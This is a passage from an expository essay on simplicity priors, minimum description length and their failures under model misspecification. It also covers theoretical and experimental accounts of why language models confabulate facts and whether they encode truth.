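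The objection is therefore strong only when there is little evidence. It is strongest for a single question whose answer nobody will check against further data.

### Whether the argument is circular

The first section's derivation of MDL from Bayes' rule assumes a prior that favours short hypotheses. Someone who doubts that short hypotheses are more probable has no reason to accept that prior.

Solomonoff proved that his predictor succeeds on every computable source, but Sterkenburg argues that its preference for short programs is not what makes it succeed. He relies on a theorem that two ways of constructing universal priors produce exactly the same set of priors. One is Solomonoff's weighting of programs by length. The other lists all the sources whose probabilities a program can approximate from below and gives them any positive weights that a program can compute. The proof of success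 needs every source on the list to have some positive weight, a property called dominance, and describing the prior in terms of program length adds nothing to the proof. On this view, the universal prior restates an assumption that the data come from an effective source, meaning one that some program can simulate or approximate.

The same issue arises in a simpler setting with the Occam bound, which holds for any code fixed in advance. Someone could give an elaborate conspiracy theory a 10-bit codeword, and it would count as a short hypothesis under the bound. If the theory then correctly predicted thousands of independent observations, we would have good reason to trust it, because very few hypotheses can have 10-bit codewords, not because the theory was simple in any ordinary sense. Every prior over an infinite list also has to favour some hypotheses, because at most 1,000 of them can have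 a probability of a thousandth or more. The matching code gives those hypotheses the short codewords, whatever they are. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to prefer simplicity has no content until somebody specifies which code to use.

Defenders of Solomonoff's method agree that it relies on this assumption but think the assumption is mild. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that the source need only be computable, and that the universal prior therefore settles the old question of how to choose prior probabilities. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* calls this prior superior to all others because it dominates them.

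Another defence, which makes no claim about nature, starts from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but that it may be possible to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. Sterkenburg shows that a weighted mixture of all computable predictors comes close to this, because the previous section's limit on extra bits holds for the mixture on every sequence. However, by Putnam's argument the mixture is not computable, so nobody can use it. Allowing a wider class of methods doesn't help, because a version of the same argument applies to that class.

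The charge of circularity applies to more than simplicity, because Sterkenburg starts from the view that every method of learning from experience rests on assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. The objection does rule out the idea that short hypotheses have a special claim to be true that needs no assumptions. A simplicity prior still lets a learner find a short source sooner, just as a prior that favoured another kind of source would let it find that kind sooner. Which prior is better depends on which sources the world contains.

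### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every possible way of labelling a set of cases is equally likely, every learner averages 50% accuracy on yes-or-no cases it has not seen. This is the best known of the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose there are ten cases and the first nine are all labelled "no". The tenth could be "no" or "yes". Ten noes have a shorter description than nine noes and a yes, but Wolpert's assumption makes the two labellings equally likely, so a learner who prefers the shorter one is right half the time. By a related theorem, for every learner there is a task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly.

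Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are nothing like draws from Wolpert's uniform distribution. Nearly all possible labellings of a large dataset are incompressible, so assuming that they are equally likely in effect means assuming that the data contain no patterns. In their version of the theorem, they prove that if the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier whose description is much shorter than the data can do appreciably better than chance, even on its training data.

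They then tested whether real data look like this. They trained networks on a range of tabular datasets and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and used the networks to compress the labels. Even counting the bits for the network's weights and the code that runs it, the labels of most datasets took far fewer bits than random labels would. They also turned tables of data on subjects such as flight delays into images, with one pixel per column, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. These networks still did well on new cases, and a bound similar to the Occam bound, based on their compressed size, accounted for most of their accuracy.

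The team also found a bias toward simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer, and the largest version assigned simple sequences more probability than the smallest did. Untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also produced repetitive sequences far more often than would be expected by chance.

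This is a good answer to anyone who uses Wolpert's theorem to argue that simplicity can never help, but it does not show that simplicity helps everywhere. People collect datasets like these because they expect the labels to be predictable, so the sample favours problems with patterns. Some of what a language model has to learn is close to Wolpert's uniform case. A list of birthdays, for example, is almost a random draw from all possible lists. The reply also makes the value of simplicity an empirical matter. Sterkenburg accepts that a match between a network's bias and the structure of real data may be important, but he treats it as the start of an explanation. One would still have to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

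### Prediction and efficiency as the aim

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that simplicity matters because it helps estimate predictive accuracy. They relied on a theorem the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved in the 1970s. Overfitting makes a model look more accurate on the data used to adjust it than it will be on new data. Under certain conditions, the average overestimate is about 1.44 bits for each adjustable number in the model, whatever the amount of data. A fair comparison therefore subtracts that much from each model's score for each adjustable number.

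A false model can rightly come out ahead in this comparison. Suppose a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time. The hypothesis that it is exactly fair is false, but using it wastes only about 0.00007 bits per toss compared with knowing the true bias. Estimating the bias from 1,000 tosses relies on a model that includes the truth, but errors in the estimate waste about 0.0007 bits per toss on average, ten times as much. Forster and Sober's argument therefore supports preferring simpler models for generalization, but it gives no reason to believe that the simpler model is exactly true.

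Akaike's penalty is also smaller than MDL's, which is 5 bits for one adjustable number at 1,000 tosses and grows with the amount of data. Statisticians have long used penalties like Akaike's to make good predictions and penalties like MDL's to identify the right model. Grünwald and Roos describe a newer method, the switch distribution, that does almost as well as each kind of penalty at its own task.

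Kevin Kelly, another philosopher, defends simplicity as an efficient route to the truth. In *Ockham's Razor, Empirical Complexity, and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (2007), he measures efficiency by how often an investigator has to change an answer before settling on the right one. Suppose a physicist wants to know how many kinds of particle exist, and new kinds turn up at unpredictable times. She has seen two and guesses that there are three. If no third kind appears, she must eventually switch to two, or she would never reach the truth if only two exist. A third kind might then turn up, and she would have to change her answer again. A colleague who said "two" from the start would have changed his answer only once. Kelly proves that, in problems with this structure, always choosing the simplest theory that fits the evidence is the only way to minimize the worst-case number of changes.

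The argument is a reason to start from "two" as the best position from which to be corrected, but it gives no probability that there are exactly two kinds. Starting there is an advantage in science, where the investigation continues, but it doesn't help someone who needs a single answer and will get no further evidence.

### When every candidate is false

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified when none of them is the distribution that produced the data. This is nearly always true in practice, according to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026). The effect of a poorly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally does not fix misspecification. In well-behaved cases, a Bayesian learner ends up at the hypothesis closest to the true distribution, in the sense that it encodes new data in the fewest bits on average.

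Even then, the learner can be far too confident. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example with only two candidates, a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. The real coin is fair, so both are equally wrong. Each head shifts the evidence 2 bits towards the 80% coin, and each tail shifts it 2 bits back. After 100 tosses with 55 heads, the balance is 20 bits, which gives odds of about a million to one in favour of the 80% coin. More than a third of 100-toss runs end with an imbalance at least that large, in one direction or the other.

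Neither candidate in that example was better than the other. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that even when a better candidate is available, both MDL and Bayesian learning can fail to find it, however much data they receive.

### How a good classifier can keep losing

In their construction, the learner has to predict a yes-or-no label and can choose from an infinite list of classifiers. Each classifier outputs the value of a different feature of the case. One version works as follows, with numbers chosen here for illustration.

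Sixty percent of cases are easy, and every classifier gets them right. The other 40% are hard. The good classifier, which comes first on the list, is wrong on a quarter of the hard cases, so its overall error rate is 10%. The others guess at random on the hard cases, so their overall error rate is 20%. The learner should choose the good classifier.

To use MDL, the learner needs a code for the labels. The standard code records which of the classifier's predictions were wrong and treats errors as equally likely on every case. With 1,000 cases, the good classifier makes about 100 errors, which can be arranged in about 2^464 ways. Its description length is therefore about 464 bits for the labels plus 2 bits to name the classifier.

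A bad classifier has a 2^−400 probability of labeling all 400 hard cases correctly. But the list is infinite, and one of the first 2^400 or so classifiers will probably get them all right. Naming a classifier that far down the list takes about 416 bits in a standard code for whole numbers. Since it made no errors, the labels take no further bits. Its total is 416 bits, compared with 466 for the good classifier, so the learner chooses the bad one, which then mislabels 20% of new cases.

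More data makes this worse. With 10,000 cases, the good classifier totals about 4,690 bits and the best lucky one about 4,020, so the lucky one's lead grows from 50 bits to about 670. The lucky classifier from the first 1,000 cases will have failed by then, but another from further down the list will have replaced it.

The cause is the code's assumption that errors are equally likely on easy and hard cases. The good classifier never fails on easy cases, so the code uses extra bits to rule out errors there. A code that allowed for the difference would need only about 325 bits to record 100 errors among the 400 hard cases, and the good classifier would then beat the lucky one by about 90 bits. The learner could have identified the easy cases, because all the features agree on them. But it can't use this information, since none of the candidate models lets the error rate vary between cases.

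The failure also depends on how the learner codes the classifiers. If codewords lengthen more quickly down the list, lucky classifiers get longer codewords, and the effect shrinks or disappears unless the good classifier's error rate is very low. Grünwald and Langford point out that the choice of code hardly matters in the long run when the true distribution is among the candidates, but under misspecification it can still matter even with infinite data.

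Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out exactly how bad the outcome can be. If the best available classifier has an error rate of e, the error rate of MDL in the worst case approaches

1 − 2^(−H(e))

where H(e) is the average number of bits it takes to record whether an event of probability e has happened. When the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, MDL can settle at 5.4%. For 10% the figure is 27.8%, and for 20% it is 39.4%. The damage is limited, and it disappears if the best classifier makes no errors. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023) found the same kind of limited harm in learners who choose the shortest program that fits every label in a noisy dataset, including the wrong ones.

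### Better compression with worse predictions

A list of 2^400 classifiers is artificial, and Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics. In their simplest experiment, the right answer is a flat line at zero. About half of the data points are at x = 0, exactly on the line. The rest are spread between x = −1 and x = 1 and deviate from the line at random. The learner considers polynomial models of up to degree 50, each with a noise level that doesn't vary with x.

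The flat line is among the candidates, and half of the points lie exactly on it, but ordinary Bayesian learning gave most of its weight to complicated curves that swing away from the line. In a related experiment, the outcome depended on 4 of 50 possible variables, and the squared error of the predictions was about three times that of the best candidate until the learner had around 100 points. It then recovered, but more slowly when there were 100 possible variables. When the noise really was the same everywhere, ordinary Bayesian learning did very well.

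The failing learner compressed the data better than the best candidate did. A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of many curves, and this average was very confident at x = 0, where there was no noise, so it encoded half of the points in very few bits. Its curve was wrong elsewhere, which took extra bits, but fewer than it had saved. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. If the model's assumptions held, the chance that the average would beat the true hypothesis by K units of log-loss would be at most e^−K. In their experiment, the lead after about 90 points had a probability below one in ten trillion under those assumptions. An implausibly short code length is therefore a warning that all the candidates are wrong.

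This is the most troubling result in the theory for the idea that compression leads to truth. The learner used fewer bits than the best available hypothesis would have, but was further from the right curve. However, Grünwald and van Ommen designed the data to cause problems, and they say further study is needed to find out whether the same thing happens with real data.

### Giving the data less weight

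One repair is to learn more slowly from the data. In the generalised form of Bayes' rule, the weight of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data raised to a power η, called the learning rate. In terms of code lengths, the learner minimises

L(H) + η L(D|H)

The learner follows ordinary MDL when η is 1 and ignores the data when η is 0. In the example with 1,000 cases, setting η to one half would reduce the good classifier's total to about 234 bits and leave the lucky one at 416, so the learner would choose the good one. This repair works by favoring short hypotheses more strongly than MDL does.

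The right value of η depends on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Grünwald and van Ommen estimate η with a method called SafeBayes. For each of a range of values, SafeBayes predicts every data point from the ones before it. It scores the average loss of single hypotheses drawn at random according to their current weights. Since it never scores a blend of hypotheses, hypercompression cannot improve the result. SafeBayes then uses the value of η with the lowest total loss. In the polynomial experiment, that value was about 0.4, and the predictions it gave were almost as good as those of ordinary Bayesian learning when the model was right, and far better when the model was wrong.

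Choosing η by code length alone did not work. It picked values close to 1 because hypercompression made the ordinary method look good. Cross-validation, which tests a method on data held back from training, worked well when Grünwald and van Ommen scored it by squared error and very badly when they scored it by log-loss.

A fixed learning rate is not always enough, because Zhu and Srebro show that in the worst case the error stays above the minimum for every fixed weight on the length of the hypothesis. The error reaches the minimum if the weight grows with the number of cases, for example as the square root of that number. If the weight grows as fast as the number of cases, the learner can ignore the data and do no better than chance. Grünwald and Langford prove that choosing the classifier with the lowest Occam bound also works. In the example, that bound is about 16% for the good classifier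 and 38% for the lucky one.

Jewson describes several families of remedies, one of which is lowering the learning rate. Others replace the log-loss, which is very sensitive to surprises. A hypothesis that gave an event a probability of one in a million loses 20 bits when the event happens, so a single odd data point can decide between two hypotheses. If a user cares about the share of correct answers, the learner can score hypotheses by that instead. The scale of the new loss then needs careful adjustment, because it determines how confident the learner becomes.

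Rissanen rejected the standard by which MDL fails here. He held that no model is true, and that a statistician should not pretend the data came from some distribution and then ask whether a method finds it. In his view, a model's purpose is to extract useful regularities and to predict, and code length measures how well it does so. By that measure, the guarantee for Bayesian averaging still holds under misspecification, because the limit on its extra bits applies to any data. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that ordinary Bayesian learning is fine for anyone who cares only about log-loss.

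The reply is sound for a user who wants short codes, but most people want accurate predictions. In the classifier example, the learner found the shortest description of the 1,000 labels, but its predictions were wrong twice as often as they needed to be.

### When the true explanation is out of reach

If the true explanation is not among a learner's candidates, a shorter total description no longer shows that a hypothesis is closer to the truth, or even that it will make fewer mistakes. More data from the same source may make the learner more confident but no more accurate. It helps to add candidates that can represent what the old ones left out, such as noise that varies between cases, or to test hypotheses directly on the task that matters.

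None of these proofs is about language models, and one cause of the failure, the assumption of a single error rate, applies to them less directly. A language model gives a separate set of probabilities for every context, so it can represent writers as more reliable on some subjects than on others.

A language model may be unable to express some explanations, even simple ones. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. Many short algorithms that would generalise well need more. A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, but only as many as fit in the text it can take in at once. They cite experiments in which transformers trained on problems with a simple recursive rule learned shortcuts that worked on the training data but failed on new cases. The rule could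 be written as a short program, but the network could not easily express it, so the simplest explanation within the network's reach was false.

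## The case that compression itself produces confabulation

A learner can learn to assert falsehoods even when all its training text is true and it is able to express the true explanation. Guo and Li argue that this happens when the learner has too little memory. It then achieves the lowest training loss by accepting every fact as true with high confidence, and some falsehoods with the same confidence. Kalai and Vempala reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, which applies even to a learner with unlimited memory. Both arguments are about arbitrary facts, and in both, confabulation results from training that worked as intended.

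### Facts as a set to memorise

Guo and Li start from a huge "universe" of plausible statements, such as every possible pairing of a person with a date of birth. The facts, called keys, are a small random subset of this universe, and the learner sees all of them in training. Afterwards it gives any statement a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the statement is a fact. Computer scientists call this task membership testing.

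Guo and Li's closed-world assumption counts every statement outside the training set as false. This makes the task easier than the one real models face, because the training set contains every fact. A learner could classify every statement correctly by storing the full list of facts. For 10,000 facts in a universe of a billion statements, the list takes about 18 bits per fact, or 23 kilobytes.

A learner with less memory than that has to make mistakes. The Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, can wrongly report that an item was stored, but never that a stored item is missing. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, a program uses fixed scrambling functions to turn the item into a few positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item, it works out the positions again and answers "yes" if all of those bits are 1. A stored item therefore always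 gets a "yes", but so does an item that nobody stored if other items happen to have set all its bits. This happens more often if the row is short.

### How much memory the facts need

A filter that accepts a random 1 in 1,024 statements, whether or not they are true, has a 2^(−10) chance of accepting a given fact and a 2^(−10n) chance of accepting all n facts. In a long numbered list of such filters, we would have to search through about 2^(10n) to find one that accepts every fact, and writing down its number would take about 10n bits. So 10 bits per fact are enough for a filter that accepts all of the facts and 1 in 1,024 of the falsehoods. Larry Carter and colleagues proved in 1978 that a filter that accepts every fact cannot use fewer bits at the same error rate when facts are a tiny share of all possible statements.

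Guo and Li extend the result from yes-or-no answers to scores, and to learners that also miss some facts. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores that the learner gives to facts, and μ_N the distribution it gives to falsehoods. As the share of facts in the universe approaches zero, the least memory that can produce these scores, in bits per fact, is

KL(μ_K‖μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x))

where the sum is over all scores x. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average number of extra bits one needs to encode the scores of facts with a code designed for the scores of falsehoods. In the filter example, every fact gets a "yes" and 1 in 1,024 falsehoods does, so the divergence is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

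If the learner gave some score x only to facts, μ_N(x) would be zero and the divergence would be infinite. Therefore, in an unlimited universe, a learner with limited memory can't reserve any score for facts alone.

### Why some falsehoods get the same score as facts

Developers train language models with the log-loss, so Guo and Li work out which scores are best under that loss. A fact with score x has a loss of −ln x, and a falsehood with score x has a loss of −ln(1 − x). (Dividing by 0.693 converts these losses to bits.) Let ε_K be the average loss on facts and ε_N the average loss on falsehoods. Unless the losses are so high that one constant score for everything would achieve them, exactly one pair of distributions achieves them with the least memory:

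- Every fact gets the score x* = e^(−ε_K).
- A fraction q* = ε_N / (−ln(1 − x*)) of the falsehoods gets the same score, x*.
- All other falsehoods get a score of 0.

The memory this takes is log₂(1/q*) bits per fact.

To prove this, Guo and Li first hold the falsehoods' scores fixed and find the distribution of scores for the facts that needs the least memory. They get it by multiplying the share of falsehoods at each score x by x^λ, where λ reflects how heavily errors on facts count, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Facts therefore receive only scores that some falsehoods also receive.

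They then vary the falsehoods' scores and find that the best distribution uses only the scores at which a certain function is lowest. This function is zero at a score of 0, rises, dips once, and then climbs without limit as the score approaches 1, so it can be lowest only at 0 and at the bottom of the dip, x*. The falsehoods can't all have the same score, because every fact would then have that score too. If it were x*, the scores would carry no information, and if it were 0, the loss on facts would be infinite. So some falsehoods score 0 and the rest score x*. Since x^λ is zero when x is 0, no facts score 0, so all of them score x*.

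For example, suppose the learner has 10 bits of memory for each of 10,000 facts, and there are a billion plausible falsehoods. Then q* is 1 in 1,024, and about 977,000 falsehoods get the same score as the 10,000 facts. If training includes as many falsehoods as facts, the score with the lowest loss is 1/(1 + q*), or 99.9%.

The learner could instead have used the same memory to store a little over half of the facts exactly and forget the rest. It would then have no information about any statement it hadn't stored, and the best score for all of those would be about 0.3. Its average loss over equal numbers of facts and falsehoods would be more than 0.6 bits per statement, compared with about 0.006 bits for the confabulating learner. Training by log-loss therefore strongly favours the confabulating learner, but a user who would rather get no answer than a false one might choose the forgetful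 learner, because it could limit its assertions to the facts it had stored.

The 99.9% depends on the mix of training examples. With 100,000 falsehoods for every fact, as in the universe itself, the same memory would minimize loss by giving facts and some falsehoods the same score of about 1%, which is too low to count as confident. The theorem therefore guarantees that some falsehoods score the same as facts, but that score is high only if facts are common enough relative to falsehoods in training.

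We can use the same numbers to see how a model might invent a birthday. If each wrong date has a 1 in 1,024 chance of looking like a fact, at least one of the 365 dates will look like a fact for about 30% of the people the model has never read about.

### Why a threshold doesn't help

Accepting only statements that score above some threshold would not separate facts from falsehoods for the learner in the example. The facts and the 977,000 falsehoods have exactly the same score, so any threshold either accepts them all or rejects them all.

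A learner that used its memory differently could trade some facts for fewer falsehoods. Guo and Li show that if it accepts a share a of the facts and a share b of the falsehoods, the memory it needs per fact is at least

a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With 10 bits per fact, a learner that gave up a tenth of the facts could reduce b from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 3,200, which would cut the number of accepted falsehoods from 977,000 to about 315,000. As long as the system has no other source of information about the facts, the limit applies however it reaches its decision, including by a chain of checks that ends in a single score.

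Guo and Li conclude that in an unlimited universe, any learner with limited memory will accept some falsehoods unless it rejects everything. In a finite universe, a learner can avoid all errors with finite memory, and the memory it needs grows slowly with the size of the universe. A universe ten times as large adds about 3.3 bits per fact to the full list.

### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

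Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers, with between 8,767 and 33,085 weights, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. They used all of these strings and an equal number of new random ones in every training step, and varied how heavily errors on each kind counted.

Most unlisted strings scored close to zero, but a visible group scored as high as the listed strings. The networks used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their losses. In one run that weighted both kinds of error equally, the network used 1.81 bits per string, and the minimum was 1.61. At 1.61 bits, q* is about 33%, so even an ideal learner with the same losses would have given a third of the unlisted strings the same score as the listed ones.

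Giving more weight to recognising the listed strings made false recognitions more common. Giving it little weight spread out the scores of both groups, which the theorem does not predict and which Guo and Li attribute to the network's design. The fit also worsened when facts were no longer rare. When facts made up 30% of the universe, the networks used 40% to 45% more information than the minimum.

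The second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion weights. Guo and Li left those weights unchanged and trained between 100,000 and 210,000 new ones, a common way to adapt a model that takes little compute. The model had to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and correct check digits, so they looked like real ones.

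Over twelve runs, the model used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum, averaging about 18%. The results for ISBNs and random numbers were in the same range. Pretraining made learning much faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors. In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per number. An ideal learner with that much memory would still give about one false ISBN in eleven the same score as the real ones.

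These are good tests of the theorem, but they are further from what chatbots do. The networks learned from labelled examples of facts and falsehoods and scored each one, whereas a language model learns mostly from unlabelled text and then has to write its own answer.

The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to how much it will memorise. The from-scratch networks stored about 2 bits per weight, but the weights added to Qwen3.5-2B stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each. Guo and Li argue that training also discourages memorisation. They cite an experiment with 400,000 invented biographical profiles, in which a model with 253 million weights correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in training. For the people it had failed to learn, it wrote grammatical profiles with false details.

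### Facts that appear only once

More memory would remove the errors that Guo and Li describe, but not the ones that Kalai and Vempala describe. Kalai and Vempala consider a model that reads a sample of true statements and then writes new statements with no prompt. The statements are arbitrary, like a post about who ate what for lunch and why. Nothing in the sample shows which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones.

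Suppose half of the posts in a large sample each report something that no other post in the sample does. Then about half of the next posts from the same source will also report something new. This estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is accurate for any source if the sample is large. If a model trained on the sample matches the source, about half of its output should therefore be posts with claims that aren't in the sample. Since the model can't distinguish the true new claims from the false ones, nearly all of the new claims it generates will be false.

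The requirement that the model match its source is a form of calibration. Among the pieces of information that the model produces with a given probability, the average probability in real text must be the same. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n

where M is the fraction of the n training statements that report a fact found nowhere else in the sample, F is the number of facts and H is the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind. The proof also assumes that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. If 200,000 of a million training statements are unique and falsehoods are numerous enough to make F/H negligible, a perfectly calibrated model confabulates at least 19.3% of the time.

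The argument links compression to calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that if a model is miscalibrated in the relevant sense, scaling some of its probabilities up or down would reduce its log-loss. A model at the minimum of its loss should therefore be calibrated, provided it can make that adjustment. A model that only repeated its training documents would never output a falsehood if those documents were all true, but it would give new documents a probability of zero and therefore an infinite code length.

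The same paper extends the argument to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". It compares writing answers with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. The judge sees an even mixture of valid answers and random errors, and accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If the judge wrongly accepts a share f of the errors, those errors together have a probability of more than f, so the model writes them at least that often. If the judge wrongly rejects a share r of the valid answers, a calibrated model must also place a share of about r of its own output below the threshold. There are too few valid answers to fill that share, so most of it is errors. Adding the two shares gives

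error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − miscalibration

where V is the number of valid answers. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of answer makes up only half of the judge's test.

For arbitrary facts, this again gives a lower bound on the error rate, based on the share of questions that appear only once in training. If such questions make up 20% of a billion training examples about birthdays, a calibrated model gives wrong answers at least 19% of the time. The paper also describes an efficient algorithm whose error rate is close to this bound, so the bound cannot be much higher.

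*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in controlled experiments. The results support the general pattern that confabulation depends on the share of unique facts and on miscalibration, but the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what drives confabulation than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

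A model that gives up calibration can still confabulate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how much probability a model, calibrated or not, gives to statements outside its training data. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that facts are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that produces new statements will, with high probability, produce false ones, and more training data alone does not prevent this.

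A model can still avoid errors by declining to say anything new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". The paper treats confabulation as inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Training them further to be useful assistants can reduce confabulation but make them less well calibrated. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less so afterward.

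Confabulation that survives further training may have a cause unrelated to compression. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and gave three different wrong dates, although the question asked for the date only if it was known.

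### Whether enough data makes confabulation negligible

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used the theory of computation to argue that confabulation is inevitable. They proved that for some possible sets of correct answers, every language model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that an infinite set of questions can still have a tiny probability. For example, if each whole number i from 0 up is drawn with probability 2^−(i+1), the infinitely many numbers above 100 together turn up less than once in 10^30 draws on average.

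A suitable training method can provably make the probability of a wrong answer as small as desired if there are enough training questions, they come from the same source as later questions, and their answers are all acceptable. The proof uses a program called a rote memoriser, which stores question-and-answer pairs and gives an empty reply to any question it hasn't stored. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question that anyone is likely to ask.

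The amount of data required can be enormous, because the proof assumes nothing about language or how answers relate to each other. It grows with the number of possible questions, and there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this. They say their aim is to refute the practical significance of the computability results, and that reasonable assumptions about language would reduce the data needed.

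The reply refutes the claim that logic alone makes frequent confabulation unavoidable. It doesn't conflict with Guo and Li, because the rote memoriser has unlimited memory. It is also compatible with Kalai and Vempala, whose bound falls towards zero when the training data contains nearly everything anyone will ask about. Real models have neither unlimited memory nor such complete data.

### Patterns, outside memory and current models

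Both main arguments depend on the assumption that a model can tell whether a statement is true only by having seen it in training. This doesn't hold for facts that follow a pattern, such as multiplication, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to confabulate about them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes errors like miscounting the letters in a word to the model being poor at the task, and notes that a model reasoning step by step can count them reliably.

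Patterns also help with arbitrary facts, because they reduce the number of plausible falsehoods. A learner that knows the rule for the check digit of an ISBN can reject nine out of ten random endings without having memorised any books. This makes the universe of plausible numbers ten times smaller and saves about 3.3 bits per fact on a complete list. Better compression of the structured part of the world can therefore reduce confabulation about the arbitrary part, although some arbitrary choices always remain. Guo and Li removed this advantage from their ISBN experiment by giving the false numbers correct check digits.

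Retrieval addresses the memory limit directly by having a system search a collection of documents before it answers. In the earlier example, a complete list of the facts took only 23 kilobytes, and a model that can consult the list doesn't need to keep all of it in its weights. Kalai and Vempala point out that a database can help even if it contains only the training data, since a model may confabulate about facts that it read many times but failed to store. They give the example of titles of published articles, which usually appear in many places. Their bound therefore doesn't explain why a model would invent such titles, but limited capacity might.

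Retrieval can't supply a fact that the database doesn't contain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. A search may not help with a miscalculation either. Retrieval improves truthfulness by making the total description longer, because the facts it adds take up space outside the model.

It is harder to say how much of the confabulation in current models comes from limited memory. In its 2025 summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI said that GPT-5 still confabulated, but significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. That improvement could have come from more memory, better reasoning, or leaving more questions unanswered.

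*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measures factual memory more directly, using 1,400 questions whose answers a model can hardly infer from anything else, such as the exact year an organisation was founded. The questions exclude machine-learning researchers, whose field would be easy to guess from where they publish, and names that several people share. Each doubling of a model's number of weights adds about the same number of correct answers. Larger models therefore remember more arbitrary facts, but the number of correct answers doesn't measure how many false statements a model would accept with the same confidence. To test Guo and Li's prediction on a current model, researchers would need to measure both.

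## Whether training on contradictory text favours truth or only consistency

The arguments about confabulation depended on the assumption that the training text was true. Real training text contradicts itself, because some pages give the right answer to a question and others give a wrong one. A model trained to predict all of these pages must divide its probability between the answers. Some people expect the true answer to get the larger share, because true statements support one another and false ones mostly don't. Others think that compression favours any answer that follows a consistent rule, including a false answer that is as well organised as the truth.

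### The argument that truth is coherent

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (not the philosopher of the same name) argues in *AIs Want to Be Honest* that language models tend towards truth. He starts from science, where a new claim in biology must not contradict physics, so false claims become harder to fit in as knowledge grows. Language models learn from this body of knowledge. For example, London is the capital of England in textbooks, maps and novels, and a model that has learned this can use it to assess other claims.

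In terms of code length, the argument is that a model that can predict where Parliament meets and where foreign countries keep their embassies needs very few bits to encode the statement that London is the capital, and many more to encode the statement that Manchester is. The model could learn Manchester as an exception, but the exception would take up memory and wouldn't help to predict anything else.

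Kelly's direct evidence is weak. Much of it is Claude's descriptions of correct answers as more complete and more satisfying, and a model's account of its own workings may be wrong. He also writes that "the gradient in this system is consensus", and a consensus can be mistaken. A reader commented on the essay that geocentrism and racial pseudoscience were coherent too. The argument also doesn't cover arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

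### How a network can learn to separate true from false

There is better evidence that language models represent something like truth. For each token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Several teams have found that a flat boundary through the space of these activations separates many true statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4", from false ones, such as "The capital city of France is Rome".

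Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose why training would produce such a boundary. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that describes the moon landing as a hoax is more likely than most to go on to describe the Earth as flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better, which lowers its loss.

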